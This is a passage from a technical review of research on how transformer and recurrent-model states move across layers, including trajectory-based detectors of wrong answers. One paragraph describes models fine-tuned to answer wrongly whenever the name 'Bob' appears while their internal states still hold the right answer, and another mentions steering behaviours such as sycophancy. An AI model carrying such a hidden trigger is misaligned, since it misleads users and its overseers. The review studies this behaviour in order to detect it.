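J = (√d / |h|) · (I − hhᵀ/|h|²)

The first factor shrinks small changes to h as h grows, and the second removes any part of them along h. The stream still carries the removed part forward. The original states therefore show what the layers add, and the scaled states show what can affect the next block.

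For comparison, a path of n equal steps in independent random directions turns by about 90 degrees at every layer and has a straightness of about 1/√n, or 0.18 for 32 layers.

### How straight are real paths?

*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) measured the straightness of paths in a large set of language models. Its line-shape score is calculated by scaling every update to length 1, then dividing the number of layers by the length of their sum. The score is 1 for a straight path and about √L for L random steps. It averaged 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones.

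Training makes the paths straighter than random ones, but they remain far from straight. In a 32-layer model, random steps would score 5.7, and a score of 4.25 requires an average cosine of just 0.025 between pairs of updates. The score therefore supports a weaker claim than the paper's description of the trained paths as considerably linear. Training also changes the spacing along the path. State lengths grow roughly exponentially with depth in most trained models, while untrained models take steps of about equal length.

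Pandey and colleagues reported that harder tasks bend the path more. They gave 150 short prompts to GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Multi-step reasoning prompts had mean turning angles of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.71 radians in the three models, or 41 to 48 degrees. Prompts that only varied the wording had mean angles of 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27 radians, or 15 to 18 degrees, and analogies fell in between. The sharpest turns came at 20% to 45% of the depth. In untrained models, the difference between the types of prompt almost disappeared.

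Task difficulty is only one possible cause of the difference between families. Pandey and colleagues used the last content token for single-word concepts and an average over tokens for longer prompts, so the path may also have been extracted differently for different families. All of these angles are far below 90 degrees, which would mean successive updates are much more alike than Aubry and colleagues' scores suggest. The result needs replication because Pandey and colleagues' paper refers to mock data.

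### Llama's states as a population of neurons

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) borrowed methods that neuroscientists use to analyze recordings of many neurons. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded the last token's state before every attention and MLP sublayer, which gives 64 states per passage. They call each of the state's 4,096 dimensions a unit.

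Across passages, the correlation between a unit's values at successive sublayers was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and higher in later ones. Fernando and Guitchounts found this continuity unexpected because the architecture doesn't assign meaning to individual dimensions. But the skip connection produces continuity along any fixed direction. If an update is uncorrelated with the old value and has half its variance, the correlation between the old and new values is 1/√1.5, or about 0.82.

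Fernando and Guitchounts found that step lengths were fairly constant in the early layers and rose most steeply in the last third of the model, a pattern they call acceleration. They also found that the cosine between successive states rises with depth. If each state is scaled to length 1, the step length is √(2 − 2cos), which falls as the cosine rises. The scaled path therefore slows down, and the acceleration reflects the growing norm of the residual stream.

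Fernando and Guitchounts also found that the mutual information between a unit's values at successive sublayers dropped sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, including through nonlinear relationships. They suggest that the model comes to favour simpler, linear relationships. For Gaussian variables with correlation r, however, mutual information equals −½ ln(1 − r²), which rises from 0.51 to 1.16 as r goes from 0.8 to 0.95. It could fall while correlations rise only if the activations were clearly non-Gaussian or the estimate was flawed. The paper's formula sums probability densities but leaves out the widths of the grid cells. Densities shrink as activations spread out, so growth in the activations alone might explain part of the drop.

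### Do single units orbit?

Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's gradient across sublayers against its value. The paths circled and often spiralled outwards. On average, a path's direction of travel made 10.74 full rotations, and about zero when they shuffled the layer order. They liken these paths to unstable periodic orbits.

Any fluctuating sequence will circle clockwise on a plot of this kind because of how the axes are defined. A positive gradient means that the value is rising, so the path moves right in the upper half of the plot and left in the lower half.

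For a random walk with independent Gaussian steps, one can calculate how fast. If the gradient comes from the two neighbouring values, the average turn per step is:

90° − 360° × (1 − 1/√2)/4 = 63.6°

The second term corrects for turns of more than 180 degrees, which the method counts as smaller turns the other way. A path of 64 states has 62 turns, so the random walk makes about 11 rotations (62 × 63.6/360). Llama makes almost the same number, 10.74. The control's near-zero result suggests that the shuffle moved each value together with its original gradient, which breaks the link that causes the circling.

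The portraits also depend on the choice of axes. In the small example path, the first coordinate goes 1, 2, 3. If the whole space is rotated by 45 degrees, it goes 0.71, 1.41, 1.41, so it rises once and then stays flat. A model with its weights rotated to match would give the same outputs, and its path would keep the same lengths and angles, but its units would have different portraits.

### Is each layer close to a linear map?

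A linear description of the layers would be simpler than thousands of portraits. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) compared the states of adjacent layers in GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other models. After the best linear alignment, their similarity was 0.99 out of 1.

The skip connection can account for most of this similarity. If each update is perpendicular to the state and a tenth as long, copying the old state accounts for 99% of the new state's squared length, even if the update is a nonlinear function. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that linearity decreases when they remove the residual part, and they attribute the high score to the small size of the updates. Removing some of the most linear blocks, or replacing them with linear approximations, had little effect on the loss.

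*How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) used linear regression to predict the feed-forward updates themselves in BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions. The regression left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. The state after a layer can therefore be nearly a linear function of the state before it, even when the update is strongly nonlinear.

### One operator for all layers

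*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* makes a stronger assumption, that a single matrix A can describe every transition:

hₗ₊₁ ≈ A hₗ

Least squares finds the matrix A that minimises the sum of |hₗ₊₁ − A hₗ|² over all prompts and layers. Over ten layers, an eigenvalue of 1.1 would multiply the component along its eigenvector by about 2.6, and an eigenvalue of 0.9 would shrink it to about 0.35 of its original size. A pair of complex eigenvalues describes a rotation in a plane, which may be combined with growth or shrinkage. A 90-degree rotation without either has the eigenvalues i and −i.

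The fitted matrix A is not an average Jacobian. If every layer adds the same fixed vector b to every state, a small change in the input passes through unaltered, so each block's Jacobian is the identity. A is not the identity in this case, because multiplying the state by A also has to account for the added b.

The study fitted a separate A to each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using 100 questions per subject and the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B. The prediction error averaged 18% of the next state's length. In a comparison on five subjects, the error was 19.0%, versus 24.5% for predicting no change. This means A captures some of the transformation, but most of its accuracy comes from successive states being similar.

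From layers 3 to 33, the operator explained about 99% of the variance. This figure is 1 minus the squared error, so even an error of 0.245 gives 94%. The fit was much worse at the ends, at −4% for the first layer and 73% for the last. The researchers conclude that these layers are strongly nonlinear, but a shared matrix can also fit a linear layer badly. For example, if the first layer doubles the state and the others copy it, every layer is linear, but no single matrix fits them all. Least squares also gives more weight to states with larger norms, which favours the later layers. Fitting the first layer separately would show whether it is nonlinear or is linear but needs a different matrix.

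The study then used each subject's 50 strongest eigenvector directions as its fingerprint. For 72% of subjects, the nearest other fingerprint came from the same broad field, such as the humanities, compared with 24% by chance. Fingerprints from two halves of a subject's questions matched each other 97% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare fingerprints with a subject's average state, which might work as well, or test whether the model uses these directions.

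### Coupled Jacobians

A Jacobian describes one layer near one state, so different layers can have different matrices. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) found that a layer's Jacobians at unrelated inputs have similar dominant directions. The alignment reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was weaker in middle layers.

Aubry and colleagues compared Jacobians between layers, extending the work on Residual Alignment in image classifiers. They took the Jacobian of one layer's update and rewrote it using another layer's leading input and output directions. If the two layers share those directions, the result is close to a diagonal matrix. Layers in trained language models were coupled in this way, most strongly when they were neighbours, while layers in untrained models were not. Across models, average coupling accounted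 for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, but this correlation does not show that coupling improves a model.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* compared the leading directions that one layer writes with those that the next layer reads, in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, and found little more overlap than chance. This result and the previous one can both hold, because the two studies compare different things. For example, a stack of identical blocks could each add the first coordinate to the second, so that F(h) = (0, h₁). The updates would be perfectly coupled because all the blocks share one read direction and one write direction, but no block would read what the previous one wrote. Coupling can therefore reflect a repeated operation, even if no layer uses the previous layer's result.

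The same study reports that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the layers' average Jacobians come in complex pairs, and concludes that trained models route information through rotations at every depth. A random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with independent Gaussian entries also has nearly 99% complex eigenvalues, since only about 51 are real on average.

Its result on compression is more informative. Multiplying the Jacobians of all layers shows how a small change at the start affects the final state. In Llama, the effective rank is 436 for the last layer's Jacobian but 6.7 for the product across the whole model. In OLMo, training reduced the whole-model figure from 326 to about 42. The researchers write that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive, but a low effective rank can also come from strong amplification. A matrix that stretches one direction a hundredfold and leaves 99 others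 unchanged has an effective rank of 1.1, although it erases nothing.

### What would count as an attractor?

In dynamical systems, an attractor is a set of states that nearby states approach when the same rule acts on them repeatedly. A periodic orbit is a path that returns to its starting point under such a rule and then repeats. Looped models can have both. An ordinary transformer applies each layer's rule only once, so neither term has its usual meaning there.

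A stack of layers can also be unstable even when each layer's own eigenvalues indicate stability. Consider the matrices A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]], written row by row. All their eigenvalues are 0.5, so applying either matrix repeatedly eventually shrinks every state toward zero. But alternating them multiplies some states by about 4.5 every two steps.

We can still ask whether the difference between two states shrinks from one layer to another. Fernando and Guitchounts tested something close to this. They recorded Llama's path for the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that," then "teleported" the state to points on a grid in the plane of the first two principal components and followed it for up to 12 more sublayers. After a displacement at layer 7, 15 or 23, the path returned fairly close to the original. Displacements at layers 0 and 31 often left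 it far away, though very few updates remain after layer 31.

The paper calls this behaviour attractor-like and places it in the lower layers, but its results show the best recovery in the middle layers. The test used a single prompt, and each teleported state was set to the average in every dimension except the two plotted. The plot shows only those two dimensions, so it can't show whether the rest of the state recovered. Attention to earlier tokens could also restore the path if those tokens kept their original states.

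Pandey and colleagues' evidence for attractors comes from prompts about animals, vehicles and emotions. Their convergence index subtracts the average distance within a category from the average distance to other prompts. It peaked between 0.41 and 0.58, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for shuffled categories. But the index also rises when categories move apart. If distances within categories stay at 0.2 while distances between them grow from 0.2 to 0.6, the index rises from 0 to 0.4 without any two prompts getting closer.

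The outputs give better evidence for a kind of stability. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions of the residual stream where small changes to the state barely affect the output. At the boundaries between these regions, the output changes sharply. The regions become clearer with more training and in larger models, and similar prompts tend to fall in the same region.

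A model with such regions tolerates small errors, as a self-correcting system would, but its states need not converge. A displacement might persist to the last layer along directions that don't affect the logits. Even a displacement that does change the logits can have little effect after the softmax. If the top token's logit leads its only serious rival's by 10 and a displacement cuts the lead to 8, the top token's probability stays above 99.9%. Measuring the distance between the original and displaced states at each later layer would show whether the model removes the displacement or whether it persists with little effect on the output.

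Jaca and colleagues made a measurement of this kind in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by slightly displacing a token's starting state and tracking the difference through the layers. The difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to the original displacement. Their results for a second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, were similar.

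### Why token trajectories behave differently

Jaca and colleagues also followed the path from token to token at a fixed layer, which they call the horizontal trajectory, and it behaved quite differently. They changed a prompt's embeddings by a tiny amount and had the model always choose its most likely next token. In about 90% of cases, the altered and unaltered runs first produced identical text, and the distance between their states sometimes shrank. Then the model chose a different token in one run and read it back in, and the two runs quickly separated.

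The jump comes from the choice of a token, a step that doesn't exist between layers. Attention then carries the difference forward. When Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very short attention windows, they diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they didn't diverge, because the altered prompt left the window before it had changed any token.

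Jaca and colleagues see signs of chaos in this sensitivity, but acknowledge that the jumps prevent them from reliably estimating the rate of exponential divergence that defines chaos. Whether or not this is chaos, two runs can drift apart over a long text even though the last layers shrink small differences at every token.

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, also studied token trajectories, recording 128 randomly chosen dimensions of GPT-2-medium while it wrote 256 tokens. They combined two measures from brain research, long-range correlation and changing synchrony, into one score. The score was higher when the model wrote structured reasoning than when it repeated a phrase. It describes how the states change as the text is written, so the difference could come from the text itself.

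## Does the path tell us more about truth and error than a single state does?

Language models often write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so researchers look for signs of error in the activations. They usually train a linear probe on the states of one layer, but the probe may learn the vocabulary or format of its training questions and fail on new ones. Several studies propose that how a state moves between layers reveals errors better than its position at one layer, or at least that the signal transfers better to new questions.

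### Chain-of-embedding

An early version of this idea needs no labelled answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, averaged the states of all the tokens in an answer at each layer, which gives one path per answer. They described each path with two numbers:

- magnitude: the average step length, divided by the distance between the first and last states
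- angle: the average angle between neighbouring states, divided by the angle between the first and last states

In a model with L layers, the magnitude equals 1/(L × straightness), so a winding path has a higher magnitude than a straight one. In Qwen2-7B, correct answers had higher magnitudes and smaller angles than incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues combined magnitude and angle into two scores. The first subtracts the angle from the magnitude. The second treats each step as a complex number, with the step's length as its size and the angle as its direction, and takes the size of the average.

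They tested both scores on seven models by AUROC, which here is the probability that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one. The complex-number score averaged 75% on mathematics, compared with 66% for the best baseline, the entropy of the output probabilities. On reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension, it averaged 64% to 65%, while the best baselines averaged 55% to 59%.

All ten baselines were also label-free, so the comparison doesn't show whether the path is better than a trained probe. The pattern also reversed on mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, where the subtraction score had an AUROC of 38%, so it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones.

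### Truth as a Trajectory

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) try to tell from a model's states whether an answer to a multiple-choice question is correct. The model reads a question followed by one candidate answer. For a question about a planet that starts to rotate faster, for example, the correct candidate is "Planetary days will become shorter." The researchers record the state after every layer at every token.

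They first tried fixed measures, including step length (which they call velocity), changes in step length, curvature and total path length. Using questions with known answers, they looked for rules linking each measure to correctness. Velocity worked best in Llama 3.1 8B, but no measure consistently matched the accuracy of the model's own likelihoods. The results were even less consistent in Qwen2.5-14B. Using only the answer's tokens, only the last token, or an average over tokens made the results worse.

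Damirchi and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the updates themselves. They arrange the updates in a sequence, with the first token's updates from every layer, then the second token's, and so on. In a 32-layer model, a 20-token text gives 640 updates. An LSTM processes the sequence, and a linear layer turns its final state into the probability that the candidate is correct. The input therefore combines layer trajectories with token order.

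They trained one such classifier on each of eight datasets, which cover school science, common sense and reading comprehension. They tested each classifier on the other seven datasets and on StoryCloze, where the task is to choose the right ending to a short story. The baseline was a linear probe on the last token's state at the middle layer.

With Llama, the LSTM had a higher average accuracy than the probe on unseen datasets for all eight training sets, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. With Qwen2.5-14B, it led by 9 to 17 points for the three training sets tested. On the dataset it was trained on, the Llama LSTM was more accurate than the probe for only five of the eight training sets.

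Individual results vary a lot around the averages. With Llama, the probe won 26 of the 64 comparisons on unseen datasets, though the paper describes the cases where the probe won as few and the differences as marginal. After training on SocialIQA, the probe scored 72% on CommonsenseQA and the LSTM scored 56%. Excluding StoryCloze reduces the LSTM's average lead across the eight training sets from 5.7 points to 3.2.

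The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, scored 97% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, while the LSTM trained on BoolQ itself scored 85%. This result is hard to explain. A shortcut in the data could cause it, but the paper does not discuss this possibility.

### Are updates better than states?

Damirchi and colleagues chose updates because subtracting neighbouring states removes content that stays the same, such as the token's identity. They argue that what remains shows how the model processes the text rather than which words the text contains.

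Subtraction makes this content harder to find but removes very little of it. A classifier that reads all the updates can add them up and recover every later state, apart from the starting point. For a linear probe on two layers, the relationship is exact:

a·h₁ + b·h₂ = (a + b)·h₁ + b·(h₂ − h₁)

A linear probe on the concatenated states of several layers can therefore use any update between those layers without the updates being calculated first. Calculating them explicitly may still help in practice if it makes a useful pattern easier to learn.

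Damirchi and colleagues tested this by training the same LSTM on the original states. The table gives its average accuracy on unseen datasets with Llama:

| Training set | Linear probe | LSTM on states | LSTM on updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

The LSTM given states did better than the one given updates for two of the three training sets, though the difference on ARC-Easy was negligible. Most of the advantage over the probe therefore seems to come from using a more powerful classifier and giving it more layers and tokens, whether as states or updates. Updates clearly helped only on OpenBookQA, whose questions come with a statement of fact. Damirchi and colleagues suggest that the LSTM given states learned to rely on the words of that statement.

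The results for toxic language are similarly mixed. The researchers trained on one dataset and tested on ToxiGen, which contains hate speech without obvious keywords. Updates did better than states in three of four models, by 0.4 to 2.2 points, and worse in the fourth. States did better in all four models on new examples from the training dataset.

Reading many layers seems to help. After training on ARC-Challenge, an LSTM that read every token at only the middle layer averaged 70.4% on unseen datasets. A version that read only the last token, but at every layer, averaged 73.7%, and the full version averaged 79.3%. After training on ARC-Easy, the last-token version averaged 76.1%, almost the same as the full version's 76.3%.

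The order of the updates may matter too. Replacing the LSTM with a network that ignores order lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 3.6 to 6.1 points. But this network also received no information about which layer each update came from. Giving it each update's layer and token number would show whether the sequence itself matters.

### Adding location to motion

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* argues that updates alone do not determine what a model is computing. For example, if the right answer is 3, an update of +1 is correct when the state is 2 but wrong when it is 3. In the paper's test on ARC-Challenge, a linear probe on one middle layer chose the correct answer 68.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the LSTM on updates.

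The full state also carries the answer's wording, which a classifier could exploit. The paper therefore combines three readers, two of which receive only part of the state:

- The motion reader is the LSTM on updates.
- The direction reader takes the answer's states at six layers, scales each to length 1 and compresses it to eight numbers.
- The region reader takes the last token's states at the same six layers and replaces them with the nearest of 128 learned reference points.

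A small network turns the three outputs into one score. The detector counts as right only if the correct candidate scores higher than every other one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the combined detector averaged 67% to 75% on unseen reasoning datasets, depending on the training set. It beat both the motion reader and the probe in 47 of 48 combinations of training and test sets.

The next table sets the main claims of the two papers side by side, as differences in average accuracy on unseen datasets with Llama:

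| Training set | Motion minus probe, Damirchi and colleagues | Motion minus probe, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* | Combined minus motion, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +8.8 | −0.9 | +12.0 |
| ARC-Easy | +5.3 | +3.0 | +6.9 |
| OpenBookQA | +11.7 | +4.8 | +9.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | +0.8 | +7.6 | +7.0 |
| SocialIQA | +5.7 | +7.3 | +9.4 |
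| HellaSwag | +6.3 | +12.6 | +8.5 |

Averaged over three training sets and all eight reasoning tests, motion scored 2.7 points higher than the probe in Llama, the same in Qwen2.5-14B and 2.5 points lower in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Researchers from the same institute worked on both papers, so this is not an independent replication.

The linear probe's accuracy also differs between the two papers. After training on ARC-Challenge, the motion reader scored about 83% on StoryCloze in both papers, but the linear probe scored 66% in the first and 91% in the second. StoryCloze has only two candidate answers per question, so a stricter way of counting correct choices is unlikely to explain the difference. The motion reader's large lead on StoryCloze in the first paper may therefore be due to a poorly trained probe.

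The second paper tests several other explanations for the combined detector's advantage. Making the motion reader four times as wide barely helped, so the extra parameters are not the cause. Scaling the updates to length 1 made the motion reader worse or left it about the same on reasoning, so normalisation is not the cause either.

To check how much wording the readers preserve, the researchers tried to predict the answer's text from each reader's output. The outputs explained at most 0.9% of the variation, compared with 8.6% for the state that the probe reads. But this compares the output of trained readers with the input of a probe. Training to recognise correct answers can itself discard wording, so a fairer comparison would use the output of an equally powerful reader trained on full states.

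The experiments don't include a detector with the two location readers and no motion reader. The closest evidence comes from a version that gives each reader its own score. On ARC-Challenge, direction alone scored 73.2%, motion alone 59.4%, and all three readers together 75.1%. On a set of claims to check against written evidence, motion scored 60.3% and direction 53.1%. Motion therefore adds something on some tasks, but the ARC-Challenge result depends mostly on the positions of states at several layers.

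The detector also transferred from reasoning questions to factual errors, although it wasn't always the best way to find them. On three datasets where the wrong answers differ from the right one by a single fact, it scored 52% to 70%. Choosing the answer that Llama gives the highest average probability per token scored 58% to 75%.

### How much information survives in lens readings

A path can also consist of lens readings instead of full states. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, compared such paths with single states in three models that process images and text. They asked the models whether an image contained a certain object, then trained probes to recover other facts about the image from the activations.

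They used three kinds of input to the probes: the full state at the best layer, the tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, and the highest-scoring tokens at the output. To make the last two comparable, they took twice as many output scores as the model has layers. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results include:

| Property | Best single state | "Yes" and "no" scores at all layers | Same number of output scores |
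|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in question | 85% | 62% | 85% |
| Material of that object | 84% | 69% | 71% |
| Whether an unmentioned person is present | 94% | 75% | 73% |

In every row, the probes recovered at least as much information from the single state as from the lens path. This is expected, because the lens reduces thousands of numbers per layer to two. A small convolutional network that could use the order of the layers raised the lens path's score for the unmentioned person to 90%, so a linear probe misses some of what the path contains. With only the final "yes" and "no" scores, the probes recovered the colour 14% of the time, barely above chance, and could not detect the person at all.

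These results concern the contents of images, not truth or error. They show that a lens path can lose information that a single state keeps, but they don't show whether a path of full states would do better. Fedzechkina and colleagues also found that the lens reading switches between "yes" and "no" more often when the image is noisy or the object is inconspicuous, which suggests that the path reflects difficulty. But the number of switches would be useful for finding errors only if it predicted them better than the final probabilities do.

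### What a fair test needs

To show that the path itself is informative, researchers need a classifier that reads the path and beats the best classifier that reads a single state. They should choose the single state's layer on validation data, as *Reasoning Errors* does. Damirchi and colleagues tried 16 layers for three training sets. Choosing the best layer raised their probe's overall average by 0.9 to 2.1 points, but the probe still scored below the LSTM. Belrose and colleagues' work on detecting altered prompts shows why this baseline matters. A single middle-layer state did at least as well as the tuned-lens path on eight of nine tasks.

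The second baseline is a probe on the activations of all layers, joined into one vector. If it does as well as a trajectory classifier, the extra layers explain the improvement and there is no need to model movement. Neither of the two main papers includes a linear version of this baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a partial example. It joins three layers from all four loops of Ouro into a vector of 24,576 numbers, reduces it with PCA and trains a linear probe to predict whether an answer is correct. It keeps all answers to a question in the same cross-validation fold, so the probe can't succeed by recognising questions from training.

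The classifiers also need equal capacity. Damirchi and colleagues' LSTM has 4.76 million parameters, while a linear probe on one Llama state has about 4,000. Their most closely matched comparison, between an LSTM on states and an LSTM on updates, shows no consistent advantage for updates. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts success before the model starts to answer, tests both linear probes and small nonlinear networks on single states. It searches over layers and token positions, then evaluates the chosen probe on the test data once. Using the test data to choose the layer would overstate that layer's performance.

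Length and topic can be enough to predict the answer without using the model. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* left out two popular datasets because choosing the shortest answer was right 89% and 96% of the time. On all the remaining datasets, this rule scored below chance. That doesn't rule out an effect of length, because correct answers might tend to be longer, or many candidates might have equal lengths. Testing a longest-answer rule would help check this. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* includes a probe whose only input is the number of words in the prompt.

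*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) controls for vocabulary by training probes to recognise an abstract rule from a layer's updates in examples that use one set of words, then testing them on examples that use another. A probe that depends on particular words should fail this test.

Finally, the result should hold for new datasets and models. Both main papers test on unseen datasets and repeat the experiment on more than one model, but they train a new detector for each model, so neither shows that a detector can transfer from one model to another. Their tests also use supplied answers, often short phrases, so they don't show that the path can reveal the step where a model's own written reasoning fails.

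### Predicting an error and correcting it

A successful classifier does not explain why the model is wrong. Suppose two coordinates of the state always have the same value, but later layers use only the first. A classifier can predict the answer perfectly from the second coordinate, even though changing that coordinate would not change the model's answer.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), linear classifiers distinguished three types of failure on medical questions in Llama 3.1 8B with 51.5% accuracy, compared with 34.6% for a random control, but adding fixed vectors to the residual stream did not correct the errors. Two methods found quite different directions that gave almost the same accuracy, so good classification does not identify which direction to change.

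Neither of the two main trajectory papers includes a causal intervention. Damirchi and colleagues suggest changing individual attention heads and MLPs to see which ones affect their classifier's score. That would explain the score, but to explain the model's error, they would also need to show that the same changes affect the model's answer.

A detector can still improve results by choosing among several candidate answers, without explaining anything. Across the eight reasoning datasets, the combined detector chose the right answer 73% of the time on average, compared with 55% when choosing by Llama's own likelihoods. The detector needs labelled training questions and a separate pass through the model for each candidate, and it can only help if one of the candidates is correct.

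## Does the reading transfer to other architectures with one residual stream?

Most of the language-model results so far come from transformers that read and write one token at a time. Researchers have tried the same methods on recurrent language models, on networks that play Go and chess, and on a model that writes text by diffusion. Like looped models, these all have a single residual stream, but they differ in how they normalise it and in what else carries information.

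### What a method needs

The logit lens makes the greatest demands on a network. It works only if:

1. each block adds its output to the state, so that one can leave out the later updates;
2. the state has the same dimensions at every depth, so that the final step can accept it;
3. a direction means roughly the same at every depth;
4. the final step produces something a person can interpret, such as scores for words or moves.

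Other methods need fewer conditions. A tuned lens replaces the third condition with a map fitted to each layer. The Jacobian lens can also work without the second, because a matrix of derivatives can connect vectors of different lengths. Measuring step lengths and turning angles requires constant dimensions but no readout, and a probe needs only states and labels.

A network that meets all four conditions may still keep some information outside the current token's residual stream. A transformer's attention layers fetch information from earlier tokens, and recurrent models store it in a separate memory.

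### Two states in a recurrent model

Attention stores a record of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV instead compress the text into a recurrent state of fixed size, and each recurrent layer has its own. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, describe the layer schematically:

sₜ = A sₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

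yₜ = C sₜ + D xₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input at token t, sₜ is the recurrent state, and yₜ is the output the layer uses to compute its update to the residual stream. In Mamba, the matrices depend on the input, so a layer can retain information about some tokens longer than others.

Suppose every quantity is a single number, with A = 0.5, B = C = 1 and D = 0. If the inputs at three tokens are 1, 0 and 0, the recurrent state is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. At the third token, the layer outputs 0.25, all of which comes from the first token.

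The model therefore has two kinds of path, the residual stream through the layers at each token and the recurrent state from token to token within each layer. If A were the identity matrix, the recurrent state would also be a residual stream, running along the text. Researchers have traced recurrent states for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that in 1991 Elman used PCA to trace the state of a simple recurrent network as it processed successive words.

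### Lenses, steering and probes in Mamba and RWKV

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) reports the first broad test on recurrent language models. They tried lenses, steering and probes, and compared the results with those from transformers of similar size.

They trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV. As in transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. These results are weak evidence of refinement, as they are in transformers, because each layer has its own fitted map.

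Mamba's tuned-lens readings had a higher perplexity than those of RWKV and the Pythia transformers at the same relative depth. Paulo and colleagues suspect this is because Mamba, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them. But the tuned lens's fitted map could learn to turn the input token's direction into a prediction, so the shared matrix may not explain the difference.

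To steer the models, the researchers averaged the states at the answer letter over answers that show a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and subtracted the average over answers that do not. They then added the difference to the residual stream. Across seven behaviours, this changed the behaviour's probability by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a transformer trained on the same data. RWKV responded less strongly than Llama 2 but more consistently. For each steering strength, the researchers reported the layer with the largest effect, which probably exaggerates all these numbers.

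The same subtraction also works on recurrent states. Steering through both the residual stream and the recurrent state had slightly more effect than steering through one alone, but less than the sum of the two effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest this is because changing the residual stream already alters the recurrent state. They also found that a single addition to RWKV's recurrent state, just before the model's reply, could make the model write a whole story in French, whereas steering through the residual stream normally requires adding the vector at every token.

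Finally, they fine-tuned Mamba and a transformer to give wrong answers when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correct ones when it contained "Alice". They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in the transformer. Mamba's scores on the eleven tasks ranged from 0.46, which is below chance, to 0.97. So on some tasks, Mamba's residual stream contains the correct answer even when the model outputs a wrong one.

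### Decoding the recurrent state

Paulo and colleagues steered through the recurrent state but did not decode it. The logit lens cannot decode this state because its dimensions differ from those of the residual stream. Wang and Reid decoded it with a Jacobian lens. They averaged the derivatives of the final residual states with respect to a layer's recurrent state, which gives a matrix that converts the recurrent state into the coordinates of the final residual state. The model's final step then turns the result into words.

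They fitted lenses to both kinds of state in four Mamba models and scored them from 0 to 1 on how highly they ranked known intermediate concepts. In Mamba-2, the recurrent state scored higher than the residual stream on all six kinds of task, including the order of operations in arithmetic (0.795 compared with 0.460) and correcting typing errors (0.706 compared with 0.303). On multi-step questions, the two readings together scored 0.679, compared with 0.475 for the residual stream alone. Shuffling the recurrent state's coordinates lowered the combined score to 0.431, so the improvement did not come merely from having a second set of numbers. The recurrent state scored much lower on poetry, at 0.101.

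These results do not show that Mamba does most of its reasoning in the recurrent state. That state summarises all the tokens so far, while the residual stream belongs to one token, so a concept computed earlier in the text may be readable only in the recurrent state. A transformer stores such concepts in its attention memory, which a residual-stream lens also does not read.

Changing the concepts was harder than reading them. One simple edit replaces concept a with concept b as follows, where a and b are directions of length 1:

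x becomes x + (x·a)(b − a)

If x·a is −2, the edit adds −2(b − a), which pushes the state away from b. Wang and Reid avoided this by using the absolute value of x·a. They compared this method with the original Jacobian-lens exchange in five models, and all five named the new concept more often with the new method. But on two-step questions, the models often gave the new concept instead of the answer that follows from it, much as Gemma-3 had answered "California" instead of "Sacramento".

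### Does layer type leave a mark in hybrid models?

Hybrid models combine many recurrent layers with a few ordinary attention layers. In Qwen3.5-9B, for example, every fourth of the 32 layers uses ordinary attention. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave this model a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word. They applied the logit lens after each layer, passing the state directly to the final normalisation and unembedding.

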